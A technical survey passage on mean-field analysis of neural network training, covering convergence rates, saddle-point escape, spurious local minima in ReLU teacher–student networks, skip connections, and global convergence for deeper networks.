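dΔ_i/dt = −H_i Δ_i − (1/m) Σ_j G_ij Δ_j + sampling error

Here H_i is the Hessian of F′(μ_t) at the reference neuron i, and G_ij = 𝔼[∇φ(θ_i; x)∇φ(θ_j; x)ᵀ] is the effect of neuron j on neuron i. The stability criterion for a point mass has the same two terms. The interaction term can only reduce the mean squared displacement, so errors grow by themselves only where F′(μ_t) curves downwards.

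Their targets are harder to find than those of Mahankali and colleagues. The inputs are Gaussian, and the activation σ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, the standard building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable. The lowest degree k in this sum is the information exponent. While a neuron's alignment α with the target direction is small, it grows roughly like

dα/dt = cα^{k−1}

for some constant c. Growth from α = 1/√d therefore takes a time of order d^{(k−2)/2}. For k = 4 and d = 100, this is about 50/c. The velocity changes with α at a rate of up to 3c, so the general bound would multiply errors by e^{150}, or about 10⁶⁵.

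The actual growth is far smaller. A small displacement δ in the alignment obeys dδ/dt = (k−1)cα^{k−2}δ. The coefficient of δ is k−1 times the relative growth rate of α, so δ grows in proportion to α^{k−1}. When k = 4, δ grows by a factor of about 1,000 as α rises from 0.1 to about 1. The curvature is large only when the neuron moves fast, and then the neuron soon leaves the region. Glasgow and colleagues base their proof on a bound of this kind.

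Interaction between neurons can still make errors grow exponentially, even though each neuron's own contribution is polynomial. Neurons leave the starting region at different times, so one that has just amplified its error could pass the error on to another that is about to leave, which would amplify it again, and this could repeat many times. To rule this out, Glasgow and colleagues assume that a displaced neuron has little effect on the average neuron, which is plausible when most neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another.

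The result needs two further assumptions for the end of training. F′(μ_t) must curve upwards around each neuron of the teacher network, which is possible only if the teacher has finitely many neurons. The teacher's neurons must also be interchangeable under the symmetries of the problem. All these conditions hold for the target in the table if σ is even and its coefficients are nonnegative. The resulting widths grow polynomially with d, even though the training time does too, but they are not practical. For example, k = 4 and d = 100 give 10¹⁰⁴ neurons.

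### A bound for all training times

Glasgow and Bruna remove the time limit, still without noise. For the squared loss, the Hessian of F′(μ_t) is the network's error multiplied by the curvature of the neuron function, averaged over the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most C√ℒ_t, where ℒ_t is the amount by which the flow's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The total amplification of any error is therefore at most e^{CS}, with

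S = ∫₀^∞ √ℒ_t dt

If ℒ_t falls faster than t⁻², S is finite, and the amplification stays bounded however long training lasts.

New sampling errors still arise throughout training, and their sum could grow like t/√m. The neurons may drift far from their references, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the output. In a one-variable model of this effect, a displacement X follows dX/dt = −λX + √λ·ε and contributes λX² to the squared output error. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁶, X approaches 10, a thousand times ε, but this contribution never exceeds ε² = 0.0001. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound only the difference between the outputs, which is a weaker result than bounding each neuron's distance from its reference.

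The proof follows the network up to a time of about m^{1/6}. If ℒ_t falls like t^{−c}, both the flow and the network are close to the target by then. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so both stay close to the target and therefore to each other. With c above 2 and S at most of order log d, the mean squared difference between their outputs is at most a polynomial in d times m^{−min(1, c/6)} at all times. For c = 3, this bound falls like 1/√m. The same argument covers finitely many examples and a positive step size. It requires a bounded initialization and a smooth activation, and it excludes ReLU neurons that can come close to zero.

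A finite S also implies that the flow converges, which the global convergence theorems have to assume. The root-mean-square distance that neurons travel in one unit of time is at most the square root of the drop in loss over that time, which is at most the square root of the excess loss at the start of that unit. If S is finite, these distances have a finite sum, so μ_t converges in the Wasserstein distance W₂ to a limit with the lowest possible loss.

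The decay of ℒ_t is an assumption, though one can check it numerically. In several synthetic problems, Glasgow and Bruna found that the loss fell fast enough if the distribution that generated the target was smooth enough.

### How fast the flow converges

Few results give the speed of the noiseless flow in advance, and even with noise the time can grow exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron. Explicit rates appear in Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*. The labels come from an infinitely wide teacher network with neuron distribution ν, so the loss is

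½ ∬ K(θ, θ′) d(μ − ν)(θ) d(μ − ν)(θ′)

where K plays the part of the interaction U. In the main model, the neurons live on a d-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite faces are joined, and a number s ≥ 1 sets how smooth K is.

At s = 1 the neurons repel one another like electric charges. If the densities of μ₀ and ν are at least α everywhere, the square root of the loss falls at least as fast as e^{−αt}. μ₀ does not have to be close to ν.

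For s above 1, the proof gives only polynomial rates and requires a start with a small enough loss. The densities must also be positive and smooth, with a smoothness index γ above d/2. The square root of the loss then falls at least as fast as t^{−p}, where

p = (γ + s) / (2(s − 1))

When ν is uniform, convergence is slow because fine detail takes longest to decay. Near the minimum, the difference between μ_t and ν is a sum of waves, and a wave with k periods across the box decays at the rate (2πk)^{−2(s−1)}. The interaction of ReLU neurons is about as smooth as K with s = (d+3)/2, which gives the rate (2πk)^{−(d+1)}. Halving the scale of the detail then multiplies the time by 4 if d = 1 and by 2,048 if d = 10.

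Smoothness partly compensates for this, because a smooth difference contains little fine detail. With s = (d+3)/2 and γ above d/2, the exponent p is always above 1, so the loss falls faster than t⁻², the rate that Glasgow and Bruna need. But the two results do not combine into a theorem about ReLU networks in high dimension, because the required smoothness grows with d, the constants depend on d, and the setting is a torus.

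For actual ReLU networks trained on the whole population, Chizat and colleagues track the total squared length of the neurons in each direction and also derive a polynomial rate near the optimum. Before this work, convergence was not known in these settings even without a rate, except at s = 1. They prove a local Łojasiewicz inequality, a type of bound that Chizat and Bach lacked for general losses. Chizat and colleagues suspect that training must start near the optimum for the result to hold, since finite ReLU networks can have spurious local minima. Such minima cannot occur at s = 1, because Earnshaw's theorem in electrostatics shows that a system of point charges has no stable resting position.

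### Problems with exponential convergence

Training provably converges at an exponential rate in some noiseless problems, such as fitting a concave target with a network of narrow bumps in the limit that Javanmard and colleagues analysed.

Linear networks, which have no activation function, are another case. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) studies neurons with trainable input weights u and output weights v. The network maps an input x to Mx, where M is the average of vuᵀ over the neurons. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. The paper assumes that the loss is a smooth function of M and satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that its squared slope is at least 2κ times the excess loss.

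With one input and one output, the proof reduces to a short calculation. Let p, q and r be the averages of u², v² and uv over the neurons, so that r is the network's only coefficient, and let the loss be ½(r − β)². Gradient flow gives

dr/dt = −(p + q)(r − β)

The speed of training therefore depends on p + q, which could in principle shrink towards zero. But p − q and pq − r² both stay constant during training, and together they keep p + q at or above

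g = 2√(((p − q)/2)² + pq − r²)

If u and v start independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then p = q = 1 and r = 0, so g = 2 and the loss falls at least as fast as e^{−4t}.

Zhang and Peyré find a similar conserved gap g for any number of inputs and outputs. The excess loss at time t is at most e^{−2κgt} times its starting value. If all weights start independent with variance σ², the rate is 4σ²κ, which does not otherwise depend on the dimension.

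A fairly narrow network is enough here because the output depends only on the covariance of the weights. The number of neurons must be proportional to the rank of the starting covariance, which is at most the number of inputs plus outputs. A higher probability of success requires slightly more neurons. The finite network then converges at almost the same rate as the mean-field limit for all time, without a factor e^{CT}.

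If g is 0, training can fail. For example, a network with two inputs and two outputs might start with no neuron having any weight on the second input or the second output. If the target connects only the second input to the second output, no neuron receives a gradient, and the loss stays at its starting value.

Linearly independent training inputs also give fast convergence. Petit and colleagues cite a theorem by Chen and colleagues, who prove exponential convergence of the training loss for wide networks with fixed output weights and such inputs. A short argument explains the case where each output weight is 1 or −1 and the activation has a slope of at least c > 0 everywhere, as a smoothed leaky ReLU does. The velocity of a neuron with input weights w is, up to sign,

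(1/n) Σ_k e_k σ′(w·x_k) x_k

where e_k is the error on example k. A sum of linearly independent vectors vanishes only if all its coefficients do, so training stops only when every error is zero. More precisely, the mean squared speed is at least 2c²Λ/n times the loss, where Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products x_j·x_k. The loss thus falls at least as fast as e^{−2c²Λt/n}. This argument does not need a wide network. But it fails as soon as there are more examples than input dimensions, as with 60,000 images of 784 pixels.

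The flow can converge quickly near an optimum that consists of finitely many points. If F′(μ) curves upwards at such a point, nearby neurons converge to it exponentially fast, as in the stability criterion of Mei and colleagues. Without a penalty, however, this attraction fades as the loss approaches zero, because F′(μ) and its curvature vanish along with the errors. Glasgow and colleagues therefore let the curvature shrink in proportion to the square root of the loss. They note that a curvature independent of the loss requires a strongly convex penalty.

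Glasgow and Bruna also mention a result by Chizat for optima supported on finitely many points. When neurons can change their share of the mass as well as move, it bounds the difference between the outputs of the network and the flow at all times. The bound depends exponentially on the dimension.

### Saddle points in the space of distributions

Training can also slow down or stop at saddle points, where the slope is zero but some small change lowers the loss. At a stationary point, moving the neurons slightly changes the loss through the same two terms as a transport path, one from the curvature of F′(μ) at the neurons and one from their interaction. For a two-layer network with squared loss, the interaction term is never negative. If the neurons also have a continuous density, the slope of F′(μ) is zero throughout the region they fill, so the curvature term is zero and no small displacement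 of the neurons lowers the loss to second order.

Other objectives may remain non-convex after lifting, so the interaction term can be negative. Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki (2025) study this case in *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points*. They call a stationary distribution a saddle point if the interaction operator, the general form of G, has a negative eigenvalue. Their examples include a two-layer network that learns to factorise a matrix.

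A simple model shows why independent noise may not help at such a point. Kawata, Nitanda and Suzuki (2026), in *Finite-Sample Approximation of Hessian-Guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, use neurons with a single parameter θ and the objective

F(μ) = (a/2)·variance(μ) + b·cos(π·mean(μ))

with a and b positive. If all neurons sit at 0, the slope is zero, but moving them all in the same direction lowers the cosine term. Independent noise of mean zero spreads infinitely many neurons evenly around 0 and leaves their mean where it was. The neurons have to move together.

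The perturbed flow of Yamamoto and colleagues does this by drawing a random velocity field and pushing every neuron along it when the mean squared slope falls below a threshold. The field is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at different points are correlated, and its covariance is the square of the interaction operator. The push is therefore strongest in directions where the interaction curvature is large in magnitude, whether positive or negative. In the model above, the interaction is the same for every pair of neurons, so they all receive the same random shift. Ordinary gradient flow then carries their mean to 1 or −1, where the cosine is lowest.

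Yamamoto and colleagues prove that the method reaches an approximate second-order stationary point, with almost no slope or negative curvature, in polynomial time. If every such point lies near a global optimum, the method finds a global optimum. They assume that wherever the slope is small on average, its derivative is small at every neuron. Their guarantee does not help with stable traps such as θ = −1 in the cubic example, where every small displacement raises the loss. In the problem Mahankali and colleagues study, some saddle points have no direction of negative curvature, so noise alone does not ensure escape. Their proof shows that the flow avoids these points because the neurons' alignments stay spread out.

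Yamamoto and colleagues analyse only networks with infinitely many neurons. With finitely many, both the slope and the random push contain sampling errors, and the negative curvature that makes escape possible also amplifies these errors. Kawata and colleagues track the curvature along the whole path instead of assuming the worst case at every moment. Errors that grow while the neurons leave the saddle can shrink again once the curvature is positive.

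In the cosine model with a single push, m neurons provably follow the perturbed flow up to time m^{1/8} with an error of roughly m^{−3/16}. For 100 million neurons, this is a time of 10 and an error of about 0.03, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − m^{−1/16}, which is only 68% at this width. It can fail when the random push is very small, because the neurons then stay near the saddle longer and errors grow for longer before the curvature turns positive.

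The general theorem requires the times of the pushes to be fixed in advance, but the original method chooses them during training, a case Kawata and colleagues leave open. They verify the condition on the path only for the cosine model. For matrix factorisation, they prove that the curvature is negative in one region and positive in others, but not that the flow passes from the negative region to a positive one.

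## Local minima that remain at finite width

The loss F_m of a finite network can have spurious local minima at every width, even in problems where the infinite-width flow reaches a global minimum. Both can be true because a bad minimum matters only if training starts from a point that leads to it. In the cubic example, the probability of starting at such a point shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider, and experiments with ReLU networks show a similar trend.

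### Reversed neurons

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) shows that a two-layer ReLU network can have spurious minima even when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a teacher network of the same kind. Several groups had hoped to prove the opposite. The student network computes Σ_i max(w_i·x, 0), without offsets or output weights. Summing the neurons instead of averaging them only rescales the weights. The teacher has the same form, with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The loss is the squared error averaged over all Gaussian inputs, so the minima do not come from a shortage of data.

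A student as wide as its teacher has a spurious local minimum at every width from 6 to 20. A student with one more neuron than its teacher also has one when the teacher has 8 neurons or 10 to 19 neurons.

The proof starts from a numerical search. Gradient descent runs until the gradient is almost zero, at a point where the loss is clearly positive and the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. Let ε be the size of the remaining gradient, λ the smallest eigenvalue and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. By Taylor's theorem, a move of length t in any direction raises the loss by at least

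λt²/2 − εt − Bt³/6

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small radius r. The lowest point in the ball of radius r then lies in its interior, so it is a local minimum. The loss cannot fall to 0 within that distance, so the minimum is spurious. Safran and Shamir checked these conditions with software that guarantees the accuracy of each calculation. For six neurons, r is about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is about 0.025.

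At the six-neuron minimum, five student neurons each lie close to a different teacher neuron. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60 in that neuron's direction, compared with 1 for the teacher neuron itself. The other five each have a component of 0.31 in the same direction, so the six components add up to 0.94.

The identity max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2 explains this pattern. Summed over the neurons, the first term gives a linear function that depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. The second term is the same for a neuron and its mirror image. If five neurons were exactly right and the sixth exactly reversed, the error would therefore be a linear function, and the loss would be ½. The other neurons can correct most of this error by shifting their weight vectors slightly in the missing direction. Once they have done so, turning the reversed neuron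 a little in any direction raises the loss.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of teacher and student width up to 20. When the two widths were equal, the share of runs that ended in a spurious minimum was 0.3% for 6 neurons, 34.6% for 10 and 94% for 20. With one extra student neuron, the share was 0.1% for a teacher of 8 neurons and 49.1% for a teacher of 19. They found no spurious minima with two or more extra neurons, but left open whether some exist at larger widths.

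In 2021, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved that a little extra width turns some of these minima into saddle points. According to *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026), this happens because splitting a neuron in two creates a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

### Families of minima

Huang and colleagues classify the minima by the number of student neurons that point away from a teacher neuron, which they call anti-aligned. For Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the inner products among the student and teacher weight vectors. Under gradient flow, these inner products follow a closed set of equations that does not depend on the input dimension. If the anti-aligned neurons are interchangeable, and so are the aligned ones, finding the stationary points at equal width reduces to solving 11 equations. The solutions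 have a few distinct loss values, and simulated runs end close to them.

The table gives the results of 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
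| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first two columns do not add up to 100% because some runs had more than four anti-aligned neurons or had not settled.

Adding one neuron to the student eliminates the family of minima with a single anti-aligned neuron. In perturbation tests, fixed points that were stable at equal width became unstable with the extra neuron. Families with two or more anti-aligned neurons persist. Huang and colleagues stress that these are new arrangements that exist only in the wider network, not just the old minima with an idle neuron added.

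The exact rate for 19 neurons is uncertain because, in a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report 77.50% for ordinary gradient descent at that width. When the output weights were also trainable, the rates for 17, 18 and 19 neurons were 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48%. Trainable output weights therefore made no difference at equal width, although they can remove traps in other problems.

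A single extra neuron helps less when the teacher is wider. A student with one more neuron than the teacher reached the global minimum in 99.74% of runs for a teacher of 8 neurons, 75.36% for 15 and 44.24% for 19. This suggests that wider teachers require more extra neurons, though the simulations stop at a width of 20.

The extra neurons must also be able to shrink. Huang and colleagues tested a version of gradient descent that keeps every weight vector at a fixed length. With 19 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons, the best loss was 0.355, because the two extra neurons could not shrink to zero after the others had matched the teacher.

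### A trap at every width

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that spurious minima can remain however many neurons the student has, although the results for 17 teacher neurons might suggest otherwise. Their inputs are two-dimensional and Gaussian. A ReLU neuron's contribution depends only on the direction of its weight vector and on its size, which is its output weight times the length of that vector. The teacher has three ReLU neurons of size 1, with weight vectors at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. At every student width of at least three, the loss has a spurious local minimum at which all the student's output weights are positive.

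The construction begins with a three-neuron student whose loss has a strict local minimum where the neurons have sizes of about 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60 and angles of about 320°, 190° and 65°. The proof refines the method of Safran and Shamir. The loss is strongly convex in a small box around a numerical candidate, and its gradient at the centre is tiny, so the box contains exactly one minimum. The teacher's output has a kink along the line where its first neuron switches on, and no student neuron has a kink there, so the loss at the minimum is positive. Evaluating the paper's formula gives a loss of about 0.0042, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs 0.

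To get a wider student, Zimmermann and colleagues split the third neuron into several copies at the same angle, with sizes that add up to 0.60. The output does not change. The copies could still lower the loss by turning away from one another, and whether they can depends on the first variation F′(μ). If two equal copies of a neuron of total size s turn by δ in opposite directions, the changes in the output cancel to first order, and the loss changes by about

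½ s δ² × (curvature of F′(μ) at the neuron's angle)

If F′(μ) curves downwards at the neuron, separating the copies lowers the loss, and the split point is a saddle. If it curves upwards, separating them raises the loss. The stability criterion of Mei and colleagues includes the same condition.

At the third neuron, F′(μ) curves upwards. The full proof covers any number of copies and any small change to the network:

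1. Take any network close to the split one and merge its copies into a single neuron, with their total size and their size-weighted average angle. The result is a three-neuron network close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least as high as the loss at that minimum.
2. Going back from the merged network to the unmerged one adds half the mean squared difference between their outputs. It also adds the size-weighted sum of F′ at the copies' angles, minus the total size times F′ at the average angle. Since F′ is convex near 65°, this second amount is not negative.

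Therefore, no network close to the split network has a lower loss. With more than three neurons, the minimum is flat because moving size between the copies does not change the output.

The same formula shows that F′(μ) curves downwards at the other two neurons, so splitting either of them gives a saddle. The constructed minimum for a student of 1,000 neurons has one neuron at 320°, one at 190° and the other 998 at 65°.

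This point also fails the test for a global minimum. F′(μ) is about −0.015 per unit of size at 240°, the direction of the teacher's third neuron. A small new neuron in that direction would grow and lower the loss, but the nearest student neuron is 50° away.

For inputs with at least three dimensions, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that any local minimum with a neuron of size zero fits the teacher exactly, so it is not such a trap. A neuron of size zero can turn without changing the output. If F′(μ) were nonzero at any nearby direction, the neuron could turn there and lower the loss by taking on a small positive or negative size. F′(μ) must therefore be zero at all nearby directions. Because it is analytic except at finitely many directions, it is then zero everywhere, and so is the error.

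### What a linear skip connection removes

A skip connection feeds the input directly to the output. Here it adds a linear term b·x, with trainable b, to the student, and the teacher may have such a term as well. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this removes the spurious minima under three conditions:

- The teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors all lie in one plane.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.
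- The student's output weights are not negative at the minimum in question.

Every local minimum that meets these conditions has zero loss. This result applies to the three-neuron teacher above, so adding a skip connection removes its local minima with nonzero loss at every width.

The proof uses the split of a ReLU neuron into z/2 and |z|/2. Under Gaussian inputs the linear part of the error is uncorrelated with the rest, so the loss is a sum of two terms:

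(loss of a network with neurons |w·x|/2) + ½|b − b*|²

Here b* is the value of b that corrects the linear part exactly. At any local minimum, b equals b*, so only the first term remains. A neuron |w·x|/2 is the same for w and −w, so a reversed neuron no longer causes an error.

In the plane, each neuron then corresponds to a line through the origin. Suppose that the student is at a spurious minimum and all its neurons have positive size. The proof shows that F′(μ) is zero on every student line and negative in between, so it curves downwards at every student neuron. Two neurons on the same line could therefore lower the loss by turning apart, so all student neurons lie on different lines, and splitting a neuron can never give a spurious minimum. Every gap between neighbouring student lines must also contain a teacher line, so the student cannot have more neurons than the teacher. Students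 wider than the teacher therefore have no spurious minima.

The equal-width case needs a separate argument, which gives an explicit descent direction. Zimmermann and colleagues made substantial use of generative AI in searching for the proofs, and they could not turn the algebra for this step into a readable argument. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified this argument and the paper's other theorems.

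Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds even when the teacher's weight vectors do not lie in a plane. Safran and Shamir's teachers have at least six perpendicular weight vectors, so only the conjecture would cover them. The restriction to non-negative output weights may matter more in practice, since ordinary training lets output weights take either sign. For finite training sets, the theorem extends only to minima that are lowest within a fixed radius, and the data must approximate the Gaussian distribution closely enough for that radius. The theorem does not show that gradient descent converges.

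### Success rates in wider networks

Chizat and Bach wrote in 2018 that the loss has many local minima in the space of distributions, and that they aimed to build flows that avoid them. On several synthetic problems, they found that gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest exact solution has.

Bach and Chizat found that with ten teacher neurons, the success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width grew beyond ten. Each run used a new random teacher and took 10,000 steps of 100 examples. Huang and colleagues found a similar result in simulations, with a success rate of 97.26% for a teacher of ten neurons and a student of eleven, although their teacher was not random and their output weights were fixed.

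Bach and Chizat ran their experiment only 30 times at each width, which is too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from zero. The experiment also does not show whether the minima disappear at larger widths or only become harder to reach. Bach and Chizat say that explaining mathematically why moderate widths are enough is an interesting open question.

### The cubic example at finite width

In the cubic example, where φ(θ) = θ³ − 3θ and the target output is 3, one can calculate the minima and the chance of reaching them.

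If the loss is not zero, training can stop only when every neuron is at −1 or 1, so a network of m neurons has 2^m stationary points with nonzero loss. If any neuron is at 1, moving it slightly either way raises φ and lowers the loss, so that stationary point is not a local minimum. The only spurious local minimum has all neurons at −1, where the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5.

This point is a strict local minimum at every width, because

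φ(θ) = 2 + (θ + 1)²(θ − 2)

The last term is negative for every θ below 2 except −1. As long as no neuron passes 2, any change to the network lowers the output below 2 and raises the loss. Moving a single neuron just past 2 lowers the loss below 0.5.

That neuron has to move a distance of 3 in weight space, however many other neurons there are. The Wasserstein distance W₂ averages over all the neurons, so the same move is only about 3/√m long in W₂. Every other network of m neurons within that W₂ distance has a higher loss. This radius shrinks to zero as m grows, and in the infinite-width limit the distribution with all mass at −1 is still a stationary point of F but no longer a local minimum in W₂.

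Training ends at this point, where the loss is 0.5, if every neuron starts below 1, and it reaches zero loss if any neuron starts above 1. If the m starting values are independent standard normal variables, each is below 1 with probability 0.8413, so training ends at this point with probability 0.8413^m.

| Neurons m | Loss with one neuron at θ = 1 and the rest at −1 | Distance 3/√m | Chance of ending at the bad minimum |
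|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 3 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.09 | about 10⁻⁷⁵ |

The barrier in the second column gets lower with width but never disappears. Gradient flow does not cross it, and wide networks succeed because some of their neurons almost certainly start beyond it. If all neurons start between −2 and 0.9, every run fails at every width. The theorems for infinite width therefore need a condition on the support of the starting distribution.

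### How the ReLU trap fits with global convergence

The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues allows a similar comparison, although nobody has calculated the chance of ending in its local minima. In the mean-field scaling, each neuron's output is multiplied by 1/m. At the constructed minimum, two single neurons must contribute 1.00 and 1.39, while the other m − 2 neurons share the remaining 0.60. With balanced input and output weights, the two single neurons have to be about √m times as long as the others. A ReLU neuron's length can grow at most exponentially while the loss stays bounded, so if all neurons start at moderate length, getting close to this minimum takes training time at least of order ln m.

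A wide enough network may reach a low loss before then. If the infinite-width flow from a spread-out start brings the loss to 0 in this problem, a wide enough network follows it below 0.0042, the loss at the trap. After that, the network cannot end in the trap, although the trap still exists at its width.

This argument fails if the flow itself gets stuck, which early alignment can cause when the starting weights are very small and the training set is finite.

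## Networks with more than one hidden layer, and attention

In a two-layer network the output is an average over neurons, so it is linear in their distribution. Adding a second hidden layer breaks this linearity, so the lifted risk is generally not convex and a first variation of zero no longer implies a global minimum. Guarantees for deeper networks therefore rely on other properties. A single attention layer is an exception because its output is an average over heads, just as a two-layer network's output is an average over neurons.

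### A three-layer calculation

A three-layer network has two hidden layers. Neuron j of the second hidden layer receives a weighted average of the first layer's outputs and applies its own activation σ₂:

h_j(x) = (1/m) Σ_i b_ij σ₁(w_i·x),  f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j σ₂(h_j(x))

To isolate the effect of σ₂, let all second-layer neurons have the same incoming weights b_i, and set every a_j to 1. Each first-layer neuron then contributes φ(θ; x) = bσ₁(w·x), with θ = (b, w), and the network computes f(x) = σ₂(h(x)) with h = ∫φ dμ. Along a mixture of μ₀ and μ₁, h is linear in s, but f is not. For the squared loss, the second derivative is

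d²F(μ_s)/ds² = 𝔼[σ₂′(h)²(h₁ − h₀)²] + 𝔼[(f − y) σ₂″(h)(h₁ − h₀)²]

A two-layer network has only the first term. The second is the error times the curvature of σ₂, and it can be negative.

Suppose σ₂ is ReLU and there is one input, with label 1. If every first-layer neuron contributes −1, then h = −1, the output is 0 and the loss is ½. If every neuron contributes 1, the loss is 0. An equal mixture of the two kinds of neuron gives h = 0 and a loss of ½, but if the loss were convex, it would be at most ¼, the average of the other two losses.

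The test for a global minimum fails too. The first variation is now

F′(μ)(u) = 𝔼[(f − y) σ₂′(h) φ(u; x)]

At h = −1 the slope σ₂′ is 0, so F′(μ) is 0 at every u. The loss there is ½, although another distribution has a loss of 0.

The loss can be non-convex even where σ₂ has no curvature. Where h is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the output is a·h, where a is now the average output weight. The pairs (h, a) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit the label exactly. Mixing the two solutions' distributions equally in each layer gives h = a = 1.25, an output of 1.56 and a loss of 0.16.

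### Describing a deep network at infinite width

Even choosing the variables is difficult. A second-layer neuron has one incoming weight for each first-layer neuron, so its number of parameters grows with the width, and we cannot define a distribution of such neurons on a fixed space. Swapping two first-layer neurons also rearranges the incoming weights of every second-layer neuron.

Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by giving each neuron a fixed random label. The weight between two neurons is a function of their labels, and averages over neurons become averages over labels. Training changes the functions according to a system of differential equations. A finite network corresponds to a finite random sample of labels in each layer.

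*Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* (Pham and Nguyen, 2021) bounds the difference between a finite three-layer network and this limit. Up to logarithmic terms and the effect of the step size, the error is at most 1/√m times e^{K(1+T^K)}, where m is the smaller hidden-layer width, T the training time and K a constant. The bound does not involve the input dimension, but for K above 1 it grows faster with time than the factor e^{CT} for two-layer networks.

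### Global convergence without convexity

Pham and Nguyen also prove that the three-layer limit reaches a global minimum under these conditions:

- The activations σ₁ and σ₂ are bounded and smooth, and the slope of σ₂ is never 0. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, but ReLU does not. The inputs are bounded, and so are the labels if the loss is the squared loss.
- Combinations of the functions σ₁(w·x) can approximate any square-integrable function of the input.
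- The initial weights are independent, and the first-layer weights have a distribution that covers the whole space.
- The weights converge, and the speed of the second-layer weights goes to 0 uniformly over the first-layer neurons.
- If the output weights are trainable, the initial loss is below that of a network that always outputs 0.

The proof uses the weights between the hidden layers. For a given second-layer neuron, let the error signal e(x) be the slope of the loss at x times the neuron's output weight and σ₂′(h(x)). The weight from a first-layer neuron with parameters w changes at the rate −𝔼[e(x)σ₁(w·x)], so if training has stopped, this average is 0 for every first-layer neuron. If those neurons cover all values of w, then e is orthogonal to every function σ₁(w·x), and therefore to everything that such functions can approximate. Hence e is 0. Since σ₂′ is never 0 and some output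 weight is nonzero, the average slope of the loss at almost every input is 0.

For a loss that is convex in the output, the network therefore reaches the lowest loss of any function of the input. A non-convex loss also goes to 0 if each input determines its label and the loss has zero slope only where it is zero. The condition on the initial loss rules out an end state in which all output weights are 0, where e would vanish even though the network had not fit the data.

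As in the two-layer proofs, the first-layer neurons cover all values of w at every finite time, but usually not in the limit. The uniform condition on the speed makes the argument work at a late but finite time. It replaces the Sard-type condition, and Pham and Nguyen show that the loss does not converge to the global minimum if it fails. As with two layers, no one knows how to check the condition before training, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

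### Four or more layers

Independent initial weights cause a new problem once there are three hidden layers. A neuron in a middle layer receives the average of m terms, each an incoming weight times the output of a neuron below. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs have size about 1, this average has a standard deviation of about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons per layer, all neurons in the middle layer receive inputs within a few hundredths of 0 and behave almost identically. Fang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Modeling from Features* that the differences vanish at infinite width and do not reappear during training. Nguyen and Pham find that, in common architectures, all weights of such a layer shift by the same amount, so the layer effectively has one trainable parameter. Standard initialisation avoids this by drawing weights about √m times as large,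 but those weights grow without limit as the width increases.

Pham and Nguyen (2020), in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, use correlated initial weights instead. Their condition, bidirectional diversity, treats a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as two functions of the labels of the neurons in the neighbouring layers. For every pair of such functions, some neurons must have incoming weights arbitrarily close to the first and outgoing weights arbitrarily close to the second. Independent weights do not satisfy this condition because, as functions of the labels, they are noise that averages to zero against any fixed function.

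The proof for any depth has three steps:

1. One can run the training equations backwards, so every pair of weight functions at time T comes from some pair at time 0. Diversity therefore persists at every finite time.
2. The first layer can approximate any function of the input. Since second-layer neurons have all possible patterns of incoming weights, their inputs h cover all square-integrable functions of x. The same argument carries this property up to the last hidden layer.
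3. When the output weights stop changing, the slope of the loss is orthogonal to the outputs of all these neurons, so it is 0.

The theorem requires bounded activations and again assumes that the weights converge. It covers the same non-convex losses as the three-layer version. Its main limitation is that the initial weights are not independent, whereas practitioners normally draw them independently.

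### Convexity in other variables

A deep network can still be convex after a change of variables, according to Fang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Convex Formulation of Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks*. At infinite width, the last hidden layer has a density ρ over features z, where each feature is a function of the input. If u(z) is the output weight of feature z, the network computes

f(x) = ∫ u(z) z(x) ρ(z) dz

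With v = uρ as the variable, the output is linear in v, and ρ disappears from the loss but remains in the penalty. Weight decay on the output weights, ∫u²ρ dz, becomes ∫(v²/ρ) dz, which is convex in v and ρ together, so the penalised problem for this layer is convex. Fang and colleagues apply the same change of variables to every layer and obtain a convex problem for a class of penalties, though they note that they did not state all of their analysis with full rigour.

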